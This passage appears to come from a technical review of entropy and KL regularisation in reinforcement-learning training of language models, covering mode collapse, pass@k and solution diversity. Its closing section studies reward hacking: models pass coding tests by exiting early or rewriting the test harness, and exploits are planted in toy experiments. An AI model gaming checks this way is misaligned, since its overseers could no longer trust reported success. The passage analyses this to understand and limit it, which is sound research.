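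STARE raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.1% to 54.4%, and gains in five other set-ups ranged from 3.4 to 5.9 points. Over 5,000 steps, the baseline's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 1,000, while STARE's kept rising. The method takes little compute because it ranks tokens by their probability instead of calculating each one's effect on entropy. This ranking is approximate: tokens whose reward would raise entropy made up about 60% of those selected early in training, and this share later reached about 95%.

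An earlier method, from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), adds an extra term to each token's advantage, based on that token's entropy. Responses kept getting longer beyond 1,000 training steps, and rewards late in training were slightly higher than with GRPO. But longer responses do not necessarily contain better reasoning, and the method scored 43.5% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, below the baseline's 44.2%.

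Xu and colleagues' on-policy entropy flow optimisation does estimate each token's effect on entropy. Let U be the total increase from tokens that raise entropy and D the total decrease from tokens that lower it. The algorithm multiplies the first group's updates by 1 + λ and the second group's by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

If D is 3 and U is 1, then λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The estimated net change in entropy is then zero, so the method is designed to keep entropy at its current level rather than move it to a particular value.

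The method scored 52.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.5% for ordinary GRPO. But GRPO scored 50.1% with just one update per batch and a higher learning rate to match the larger updates. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the change in training schedule, though entropy still collapsed in that run. This on-policy training took 149 seconds per batch, compared with 158 for eight updates.

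It is less clear how much the adaptive balancing contributes. The average λ was only 0.001, and a constant λ of this size scored 49.8%. Xu and colleagues present this as an improvement over on-policy GRPO, which their ablation lists at 45.5%. However, their main results list ordinary GRPO at 45.5% and on-policy GRPO at 50.1%, and the constant λ brought no gain over the 50.1%.

### Discarding responses to follow a schedule

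Entrocraft, the method in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), controls entropy by selecting which whole responses to train on. The designer sets a target range for entropy and can change it during training, as with a learning rate. The algorithm discards responses with positive advantages when entropy is below the range, and those with negative advantages when entropy is above it.

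Li and colleagues proved that rewarding a sufficiently likely response lowers entropy and penalising it raises entropy. Their proof does not assume that every context has its own logits. They also found that successful responses were consistently more likely than unsuccessful ones, which explains why entropy falls under GRPO even though its advantages average to zero.

Of the schedules tested, a linear decrease from a high entropy target to a slightly lower one worked best. With Entrocraft, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and training kept improving the model for up to four times as long before levelling off. Pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50% higher than the baseline's. Entrocraft uses about as much compute as ordinary training, or less, because the discarded responses need no gradients.

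However, the model still has to generate the responses that the filter removes, and it learns nothing from its successes while entropy is too low. Jin and colleagues' model was slightly less accurate when it trained only on negative advantages throughout, so leaving the filter on for too long could reduce accuracy.

### How do the gains compare?

The table gives average accuracy for each method and for the baseline its developers trained. Entrocraft is omitted because its main results are a comparison between models of different sizes and an improvement in pass@32.

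| Method | Model | Task | Baseline | Accuracy, baseline → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics benchmarks | Dr.GRPO with clip-higher | 44.2% → 46.1% |
| TRE, 99% version | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | PPO | 73.5% → 74.3% |
| TRE, 99% version | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | PPO | 72.4% → 75.3% |
| ERA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | 45.7% → 50.2% |
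| Clip-Cov | Qwen2.5-7B | Seven mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | 38.6% → 40.4% |
| KL-Cov | Qwen2.5-7B | Seven mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | 38.6% → 40.6% |
| STARE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | On-policy GRPO with dynamic sampling | 49.1% → 54.4% |
| On-policy entropy flow optimisation | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | On-policy GRPO | 50.1% → 52.4% |

These results are not comparable enough to rank the methods. The baselines for Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone range from 44.2% to 50.1%, a wider gap than any gain in the table. ERA's final score is about the same as Xu and colleagues' baseline, which does nothing to preserve entropy. The studies also use different benchmark sets, response length limits and sampling settings.

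Some comparisons in these papers are also weaker than they look. Jiang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both chose the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, which inflates scores, especially for runs whose accuracy fluctuates. Luo and colleagues took most of the scores for competing methods from other papers, so the comparison with their own baseline is fairer than the one with *DAPO*, where they report larger leads.

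### When entropy rises before training breaks down

All these methods aim to prevent entropy from falling too far, but training can also fail with entropy rising. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied runs in which the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed low. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B also on questions that required searching Wikipedia text and tables. In all four combinations of model and data, entropy rose sharply as the reward fell.

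They then estimated how much each token's update would change entropy and removed the updates with the largest predicted increases. All four runs stayed stable. When they also removed the updates with the largest predicted decreases, training broke down earlier than with no filter. On one mathematics dataset, Gemma's training broke down at about step 500 without a filter and at about step 250 with both kinds of update removed. The first filter therefore did not help simply by reducing the amount of training.

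This is good evidence that controlling these updates prevents breakdown, but it does not fully establish that entropy is the cause. The estimate is proportional to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the filter also removes some oversized updates that could be harmful for other reasons.

The finding is compatible with the usual decline in entropy because YSS and colleagues deliberately chose settings prone to breakdown. They set ε_high to 9, so a token could become ten times as likely within a round before clipping applied, compared with 1.28 times under the usual clip-higher setting. They also made four updates per batch. With ordinary clipping, rewards for likely tokens tend to dominate and entropy falls. Such a loose upper limit can give rewards for rare tokens a much larger effect, so entropy can rise instead.

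Luo and colleagues' analysis suggests that a rise in entropy can reinforce itself, just as a collapse does, because the model then samples more rare tokens, and rewarding those tokens raises entropy further. A training run can therefore drift towards very high or very low entropy, depending on which updates dominate.

### Choosing an entropy target

Exploding entropy does more damage than collapsing entropy. It can wipe out most of a model's accuracy within a few dozen steps, whereas a model whose entropy collapses may stop improving early but keeps what it has learned. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, for example, the model that lost almost all its entropy was about as accurate as the one that kept it. Setting a moderate target is therefore safer than aiming for as much entropy as possible.

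A plain bonus keeps pushing entropy up however high it gets, so it also helps if a replacement can lower entropy as well as raise it. SIREN, ERA and Entrocraft can all lower entropy when it is too high. STARE only stops raising it and relies on GRPO to bring it down, which may not happen under settings like those of YSS and colleagues.

No single entropy target suits every method, partly because the methods measure different things. STARE's target of 0.3 nats is an average over all tokens. ERA's lower threshold applies only to the most uncertain fifth of tokens in each response, and is 0.45 nats for the first 600 steps and 0.2 for the next 500. SIREN uses the model's starting entropy, so no value has to be chosen. ERA and Entrocraft lower their targets during training. Li and colleagues' comparison of schedules supports doing so, but the best starting level and rate of decline may depend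 on the model and the data.

A target for average entropy also does not control which tokens the entropy comes from. A choice between two sensible tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. A 90–10 choice has the same entropy if 1% of the probability is moved to nonsense tokens spread across the vocabulary. If this happened at every token, almost every 1,000-token response would contain nonsense, even though the entropy curve would look the same. Tracking how much probability lies outside the most likely tokens would distinguish the two cases.

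## Does higher entropy keep a model's solutions diverse?

Reinforcement learning can eliminate a correct way of solving a problem even when the checker rewards it as highly as the one that remains. Researchers hope that keeping entropy high will prevent this, but the evidence is limited. A model does seem to lose some of its strategies when entropy falls almost to zero. Above that level, higher token-level entropy has not reliably come with more strategies or more solved problems.

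### Why the commoner correct answer wins

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another correct answer with probability 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. Each "answer" could be a whole solution, such as an algebraic or a geometric proof. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are +0.2, +0.2 and −0.8. An exact step of ordinary policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage:

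| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commoner correct | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.12 | 0.641 |
| Rarer correct | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.04 | 0.197 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 | 0.162 |

The last column assumes a learning rate of 1. The rarer correct answer loses probability even though its logit rises, because the more common answer's logit rises three times as much.

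The gap then widens by itself. With very small steps, the logits z₁ and z₂ of the two correct answers change at rates proportional to those answers' probabilities, so exp(−z₁) − exp(−z₂) stays constant and one can calculate the whole path. By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the more common correct answer has about 90% and the rarer one 9%. With unlimited training, the rarer answer's share approaches zero, but more and more slowly, because the updates shrink as the wrong answer disappears.

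The update rule causes this. Poor exploration can't explain it, since the gradient was exact, and neither can the objective, since every split between the two correct answers earns a reward of 1 once the wrong answer is gone. Natural policy gradient would raise both correct answers' logits by 0.2 and leave the odds at 3 to 1. Even then, sampling would shift the odds in practice, because a group of eight responses has a 17% chance of containing no example of the rarer answer, in which case only the more common one gets any credit.

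*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-return objective itself and describes a KL penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse. This account is too strong for answers with exactly equal rewards, but the proposed remedy, dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, still helps with them. For example, if two answers each have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the rarer one would earn 5 and the more common one 1.67. If each update treats the probability in the divisor as fixed, the policy settles at an even split.

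### What a KL penalty and an entropy bonus aim for

The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where y is a complete response and R(y) is its reward. When two responses have the same reward, the exponential is the same for both, so their odds stay what they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. With β = 0.25, the example's three answers end up with probabilities of 0.747, 0.249 and 0.005. The KL penalty therefore aims to remove the wrong answer and keep the correct ones at 3 to 1.

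With an entropy bonus on the whole response instead, the reference drops out:

π(y) ∝ exp(R(y)/α)

Every correct string now gets the same weight, however unlikely it was under the original model. The two correct answers in the example would be equally likely if each were a single string, but a strategy can be worded in a huge number of ways. If there were 100 times as many correct algebraic strings as geometric ones, algebra would be 100 times as likely.

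Wrong strings also add to the entropy. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about e^11,918 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Even if e^300 of them were correct, the correct texts would have more total probability than the wrong ones only for α below about 0.00009. With a larger α, the optimal policy would produce mostly nonsense, as plain entropy bonuses tend to do in practice when the coefficient is too high.

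Using both terms raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + α), so when the coefficients are equal, the odds between the correct answers fall from 3 to √3, or about 1.7.

### Is KL-regularised training designed to collapse?

These formulas come from GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse means concentrating on one kind of output when several would do. They argue that it results naturally from solving the regularised problem correctly, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

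The argument is convincing when rewards differ. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. Entropy regularisation has the same problem. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 gives all correct answers the same reward, though an added length penalty could make their rewards differ.

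When rewards are equal, the theory shows only that the optimum never favours a correct answer to which the reference model gave a low probability, even if β is lowered. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want all high-reward answers to have high probability. But a model that keeps its original odds is still as diverse among its correct answers as it was before. Using a forward KL penalty instead of the usual reverse one, as researchers often recommend for diversity, also leaves these odds unchanged.

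*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every action keeps some probability. The two papers use "collapse" in different senses. A response with a probability of 10^−43 is still possible, but in practice the model will never write it.

In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, the model narrowed further than the theory predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both numbers a reward of 1. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number. Most collapsed onto 1, which the original model favoured, but others collapsed onto 2. The optimum can't explain this difference because it has the same odds in every run. Training itself is the more likely cause, since it amplifies early differences, as in the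 example above.

Their remedy, MARA, raises the reward of good but unlikely responses. It picks a likely good response z as an anchor and gives every other good response y a reward of

R(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the rarer correct answer would receive a reward of 1.11 instead of 1, just enough to make the two correct answers equally likely at the optimum. On the number task, many runs with MARA learned to produce 1 and 2 almost equally often. MARA changes the reward for whole responses and adds no bonus for token-level entropy.

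### Pass@k

Strategies are hard to count, so most studies use pass@k instead. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they sample n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and use the estimator

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct response. If two of eight responses are correct and k is 4, then 15 of the 70 possible choices contain no correct response, and pass@4 is 79%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the first formula would give 68%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

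Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, so a model can lose strategies without its pass@k changing. In the three-answer example, the rarer correct answer loses most of its probability while the success rate rises from 80% to 99%. The loss may show up on a different problem, because all of a model's responses come from the same weights. Training that favours algebra on problems where both approaches work could also suppress geometry on problems where only geometry works.

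A model's average accuracy can rise while its pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models trained with RLVR to their base models, using up to k = 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

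They also followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

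Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only three points and pass@256 fell by more than four.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base model's range. On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. But their evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is thin, because they measured its probability of producing them on only two problems.

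Lucky guesses are another concern, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of six problems (excluding one unclear case), and the trained model did so for four of six.

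To test the effect of entropy directly, the study raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, an increase from 0.22 to 0.47 on one benchmark. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so more token-level entropy recovered only a little of the lost coverage. The test added randomness after training, which can't easily bring back a solution that training has made extremely unlikely. Keeping entropy high throughout training might work better.

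Two other results give little reason to expect a large improvement. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128, although in theory it preserves the odds between correct answers. Among six algorithms compared on the Omni-MATH test problems, DAPO, which includes clip-higher, had the lowest pass@256, at 67.0%. The range was narrow, though, with the best algorithm, Reinforce++, reaching 69.7%, slightly above the base model.

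### How many of the crossovers are real?

A plot of two pass@k curves with an error bar at each point can't show that the curves really cross, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, applied a stricter test that required the trained model to be significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, using a confidence band that covered the whole curve at once.

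Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one model's result was statistically significant, by a narrow margin, and none was after correcting for the number of models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as important evidence. However, only half of the problems came from a benchmark that Yue and colleagues had used, and an effect may be real even if the result isn't significant. Yue and colleagues also saw the same pattern on many benchmarks, which is still some evidence for it.

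The token limit matters because base models tend to write longer responses. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's responses and 12.2% of those from DeepScaleR, a model trained from it. A response without a final answer counts as wrong, so the limit lowered the base model's score more. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, one without statistical support at 16,000 and one with statistical support at 32,000.

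For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at some k between about 11 and 63. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results did not support a loss at any k up to 128. In separate training runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all four versions of GRPO, including one with a weak KL penalty, fell behind at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. A model that learned from worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

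Training improved performance on hard problems on average, but the trained model never solved 2–3% of the problems that the base model had solved, and these accounted for the entire deficit at large k. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while a trained model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. On the problems that fell to zero, the trained model almost always finished its response and gave the same wrong answer. It still couldn't solve most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

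An uneven effect like this lowers pass@k even if average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, so its pass@256 is 92%. If training doubles one rate to 2% and reduces the other to zero, average accuracy doesn't change, but pass@256 falls to about 50%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports this account. It tested PBA, a method that helps a model keep its ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the benefit came from keeping that ability. The paper recommends that researchers report which problems a model can no longer solve, as well as its final score.

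### Long training with entropy kept up

NVIDIA researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion with ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argued that such training expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), also from NVIDIA, describes such a recipe in detail. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. They kept entropy up with an ε_high of 0.4, a sampling temperature of 1.2 and a KL penalty of 0.0001. The penalty increasingly restricted the model as it moved away from the reference model, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained.

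They reported average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from formatting, since the original model had put its answers in the wrong kind of tags. The subtitle refers to "diverse reasoning", but the results are averages over single attempts, with no pass@k at large k and no count of strategies, so they can't show whether the extra entropy preserved different solutions. Reducing ε_low from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy but led to worse validation scores, which suggests that entropy alone was not what helped.

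The ProRL model was one of the two that fell behind on Yang's clean benchmark. It did so at a k between 12 and 63, almost the same range as for DeepScaleR, which had the same base model. ProRL's measures to preserve entropy therefore didn't prevent the loss, and there is no sign that they delayed it, although the two training recipes differ in many other ways. The benchmark contained only mathematics, so it doesn't test whether long training expands what a model can do on logic puzzles. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's improvement slowed after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to decline.

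### Training on problems the model can already solve

Both sides could be partly right if training enables a model to solve some new problems but makes it lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. A fall in average pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

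They attribute the losses to overtraining. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises its pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is about 198 when p is 0.001, but less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, further training on that problem barely raises pass@256, but still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

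Most of the later training was of this kind. Over 20 passes through the data, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have preserved coverage with almost no loss of accuracy, without an entropy term.

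In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts fail, but here each wrong answer earned −1, so the model could still learn to avoid its usual mistakes. Penalising a likely response also tends to raise entropy, and the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from that or from the choice of problems.

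### Counting strategies

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured strategies themselves. They start from an exact decomposition of the entropy of a whole response Y. With p for the probability of success,

H(Y) = H(success or failure) + p · H(Y | success) + (1 − p) · H(Y | failure)

They then divide the entropy of valid successful responses into one part for the choice of strategy and another for the different ways of carrying out the same strategy. Only a fall in the first part means that the model has lost correct approaches. The exponential of the first part is the effective number of strategies, and retention is this number divided by its starting value. They define correct-solution mode collapse as a substantial fall in the effective number of strategies.

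In the example of two correct answers and a wrong one, total entropy starts at 0.95 nats and the effective number of correct strategies is 1.75. If training removes only the wrong answer, entropy falls to 0.56 nats and retention is 100%. If training follows the policy gradient until the wrong answer has a probability of 1%, entropy falls to 0.35 nats and retention is 77%. Entropy drops sharply in both cases, so the size of the drop isn't enough to tell whether the model has lost a strategy.

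The average token-level entropy on a training curve is ambiguous for a similar reason. Suppose successful responses average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.24 nats, even if nothing changes within either group. Yu and colleagues found that failed responses had higher token-level entropy than successful responses to the same questions in all 12 trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. Some of the entropy that a bonus preserves may therefore come from failed responses.

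They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms, used a model to judge whether solutions were valid, and grouped the valid ones by their core strategy. Human reviewers checked the grouping. EP-GRPO, one of the algorithms, weights advantages by the model's uncertainty. GTPO, which is meant to limit entropy growth, drove entropy almost to zero.

| Method | Retention, 3B model | Pass@64, 3B | Retention, 7B model | Pass@64, 7B |
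|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 92.8% | 100% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 94.2% | 93.0% | 89.6% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 91.2% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 93.2% | 93.5% | – |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

GTPO retained the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes, which suggests that a nearly complete loss of entropy reduces diversity. Among the other methods, diversity doesn't simply rise with entropy. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov retained slightly more strategies than KL-Cov, even though Clip-Cov's final entropy was among the lowest and KL-Cov's was higher. DAPO retained fewer strategies than GRPO at both sizes, despite using clip-higher.

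The middle methods differ by only a few points, and each model was trained once, so their order could easily change. The losses are also modest, perhaps because training made only one pass through 8,000 problems. Retention and pass@64 rose together, but the rank correlations of 0.81 and 1.00 come from only six and five methods.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results on pass@32. Park and colleagues raised it by removing the upper clipping limit, but the entropy bonus that Xu and colleagues tested lowered it. The outcome may depend on which choices the added entropy affects.

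### Wording and meaning outside mathematics

A creative task has many good answers, so a loss of variety is easier to see. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts, using a reward model to score its responses. They measured diversity by the variety of word sequences, the differences in meaning, and the number of functionally distinct answers to a prompt.

| Training | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
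|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GRPO made the wording about 20% more varied but the meaning about 12% less varied, so measuring wording alone would have shown an increase in diversity. MARA with a forward KL penalty produced the largest number of distinct answers, but its variety of meaning was no higher than GRPO's. The standard error for distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the last row differs clearly from the others.

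A similar gap appeared in drug discovery, where the model proposes molecules and the reward combines how well they should bind to a target with how easy they are to make. On one task, MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. The number of structurally different groups went from 67 to 59, with overlapping ranges, so MARA apparently didn't add new kinds of molecule. Both experiments changed the reward and did not vary token-level entropy, so they did not test whether higher entropy would have produced more varied ideas or molecules.

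## Does entropy regularisation reduce reward hacking or encourage it?

A coding model can sometimes pass its tests by making the program exit with a success code before any test runs. If the checker accepts this, reinforcement learning will reward it. Regularisation might limit the problem, because a policy that has to stay random, or close to a reference model, cannot put all its probability on one trick. It might also worsen the problem, because a model that explores more widely is more likely to find the trick.

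Both arguments are valid, so the answer depends on which effect is larger. The KL penalties in common use are far too weak to stop a model from learning an exploit that scores higher than doing the task as intended. We have much less evidence about entropy bonuses and clip-higher, because the available experiments mostly vary the KL penalty or the number of samples.

### How strong would a KL penalty have to be?

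Suppose an exploit has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model and scores 1, while every other response scores 0. Writing p for that probability, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty uses the exploit with probability

p exp(1/β) / [ p exp(1/β) + 1 − p ]

| β | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 99.998% |
| 0.04 | 99.99999% |

The change is abrupt because the penalty for using the exploit is bounded. A policy that always uses the exploit is log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, away from the reference, so its penalty is 9.2β. This is less than the reward of 1 whenever β is below about 0.11.

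*DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, and many later recipes use 0.001 or no penalty at all. With a β of 0.001, an exploit would stay in the minority only if its reference probability were below e^−1000, or about 10^−434. A specific 1,000-token response with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token has a probability of roughly e^−300, so the penalty could not keep even one such response in the minority. GRPO weakens the penalty further when successes are rare, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If one response in 16 succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24, which makes the reward about four times as large relative to the penalty.

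The robust set for rewards doesn't help either. It excludes the true reward here, because the designer's reward is too high for the exploit and correct for everything else.

### When honest solutions score just as well

An exploit has less of an advantage if the model can also solve the problem honestly. Suppose honest solutions have a total probability of 10% under the reference policy, exploits have 0.1%, and both score 1. The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps this 100-to-1 ratio for any penalty coefficient β, so exploits make up about 1% of the responses that score 1.

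On a hard problem, the same rule preserves the exploit's advantage, because the penalty keeps the relative probabilities that the reference model assigned to accepted responses. If the reference model assigns honest solutions a probability of one in a million and exploits one in a thousand, the optimal policy keeps exploits 1,000 times as likely as honest solutions.

An entropy bonus alone would ignore the reference policy and weight honest solutions and exploits by how many distinct strings express each. This favours short exploits, because a program can end with a comment containing almost any text. If responses have a fixed length limit and an exploit needs 180 fewer tokens than an honest program, the comment can be 180 tokens longer. With a vocabulary of 150,000, that could multiply the number of strings by up to about 10^932. Real training uses small bonuses and stops long before the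 policy reaches this weighting, so the figure indicates only the direction of the effect.

However, gradient training doesn't simply move towards the KL optimum. Ordinary policy gradient widens an existing lead, as in the example of two correct answers, so an honest solution that starts far ahead should extend its lead over the exploit. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so if an exploit works on many problems, the rewards from all of them reinforce it.

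*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with 100 possible answers to each. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the checker's overall error rate constant.

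Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted responses, averaged over problems. With GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them. Updates from problems that accept a wrong answer raise its probability, while updates from problems that reject it lower that probability. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

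A KL penalty counteracts both effects, including the helpful one. In the version where each wrong answer worked on a single problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the exploits' share to its starting level but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Part of that loss is probably unrelated to exploits, because the penalty also stops the model from learning hard problems. At β = 0.3, a correct answer with a reference probability of 1% can reach only 22%. These results come from a toy model with planted exploits, and the direction of the change sometimes depended on the learning rate.

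### Does more exploration find exploits sooner?

A model cannot learn an exploit that it never samples. If the exploit's probability is 0.0001 and each training step uses 256 responses, the exploit will first appear after 39 steps on average. With 1,024 responses per step, it will appear after about 10.

Raising the sampling temperature has a similar effect. Suppose the exploit depends on one choice between two tokens, and the token that leads to it has a probability of 0.0001. A temperature of 1.2 raises this to 0.00046, so the model would find the exploit 4.6 times as quickly.

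Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives an idea of how much such a difference matters. Researchers at the company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They ran the experiment with six words, which differed in how often the model used them before training:

| Word | Starting rate | Steps until half the stories used it |
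|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising, so its initial rarity delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of that rate brought the exploit forward by three to five steps, so making an exploit 4.6 times as common would bring it forward by 7 to 11 steps. Six words and one prompt are too few to establish a general law, but the results suggest that moderate changes in exploration mainly affect when a model learns an exploit.

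Wider exploration can also counter an exploit by finding honest solutions that compete with it. In another experiment, Prime Intellect combined a hidden reward for the word "silver" with a visible reward for following writing instructions. When the visible reward required passing every check, the model almost never earned it, and half its responses contained "silver" by step 38. When the visible reward was the average of seven checks, which the model could gradually improve, "silver" didn't reach half of responses until step 77. Higher entropy might therefore delay hacking if it helps a model find its first honest solutions to hard problems, but this is a conjecture because the experiment didn't vary entropy.

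Larger experiments on code also support the discovery argument. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Increasing the number of responses per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could bring forward the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole.

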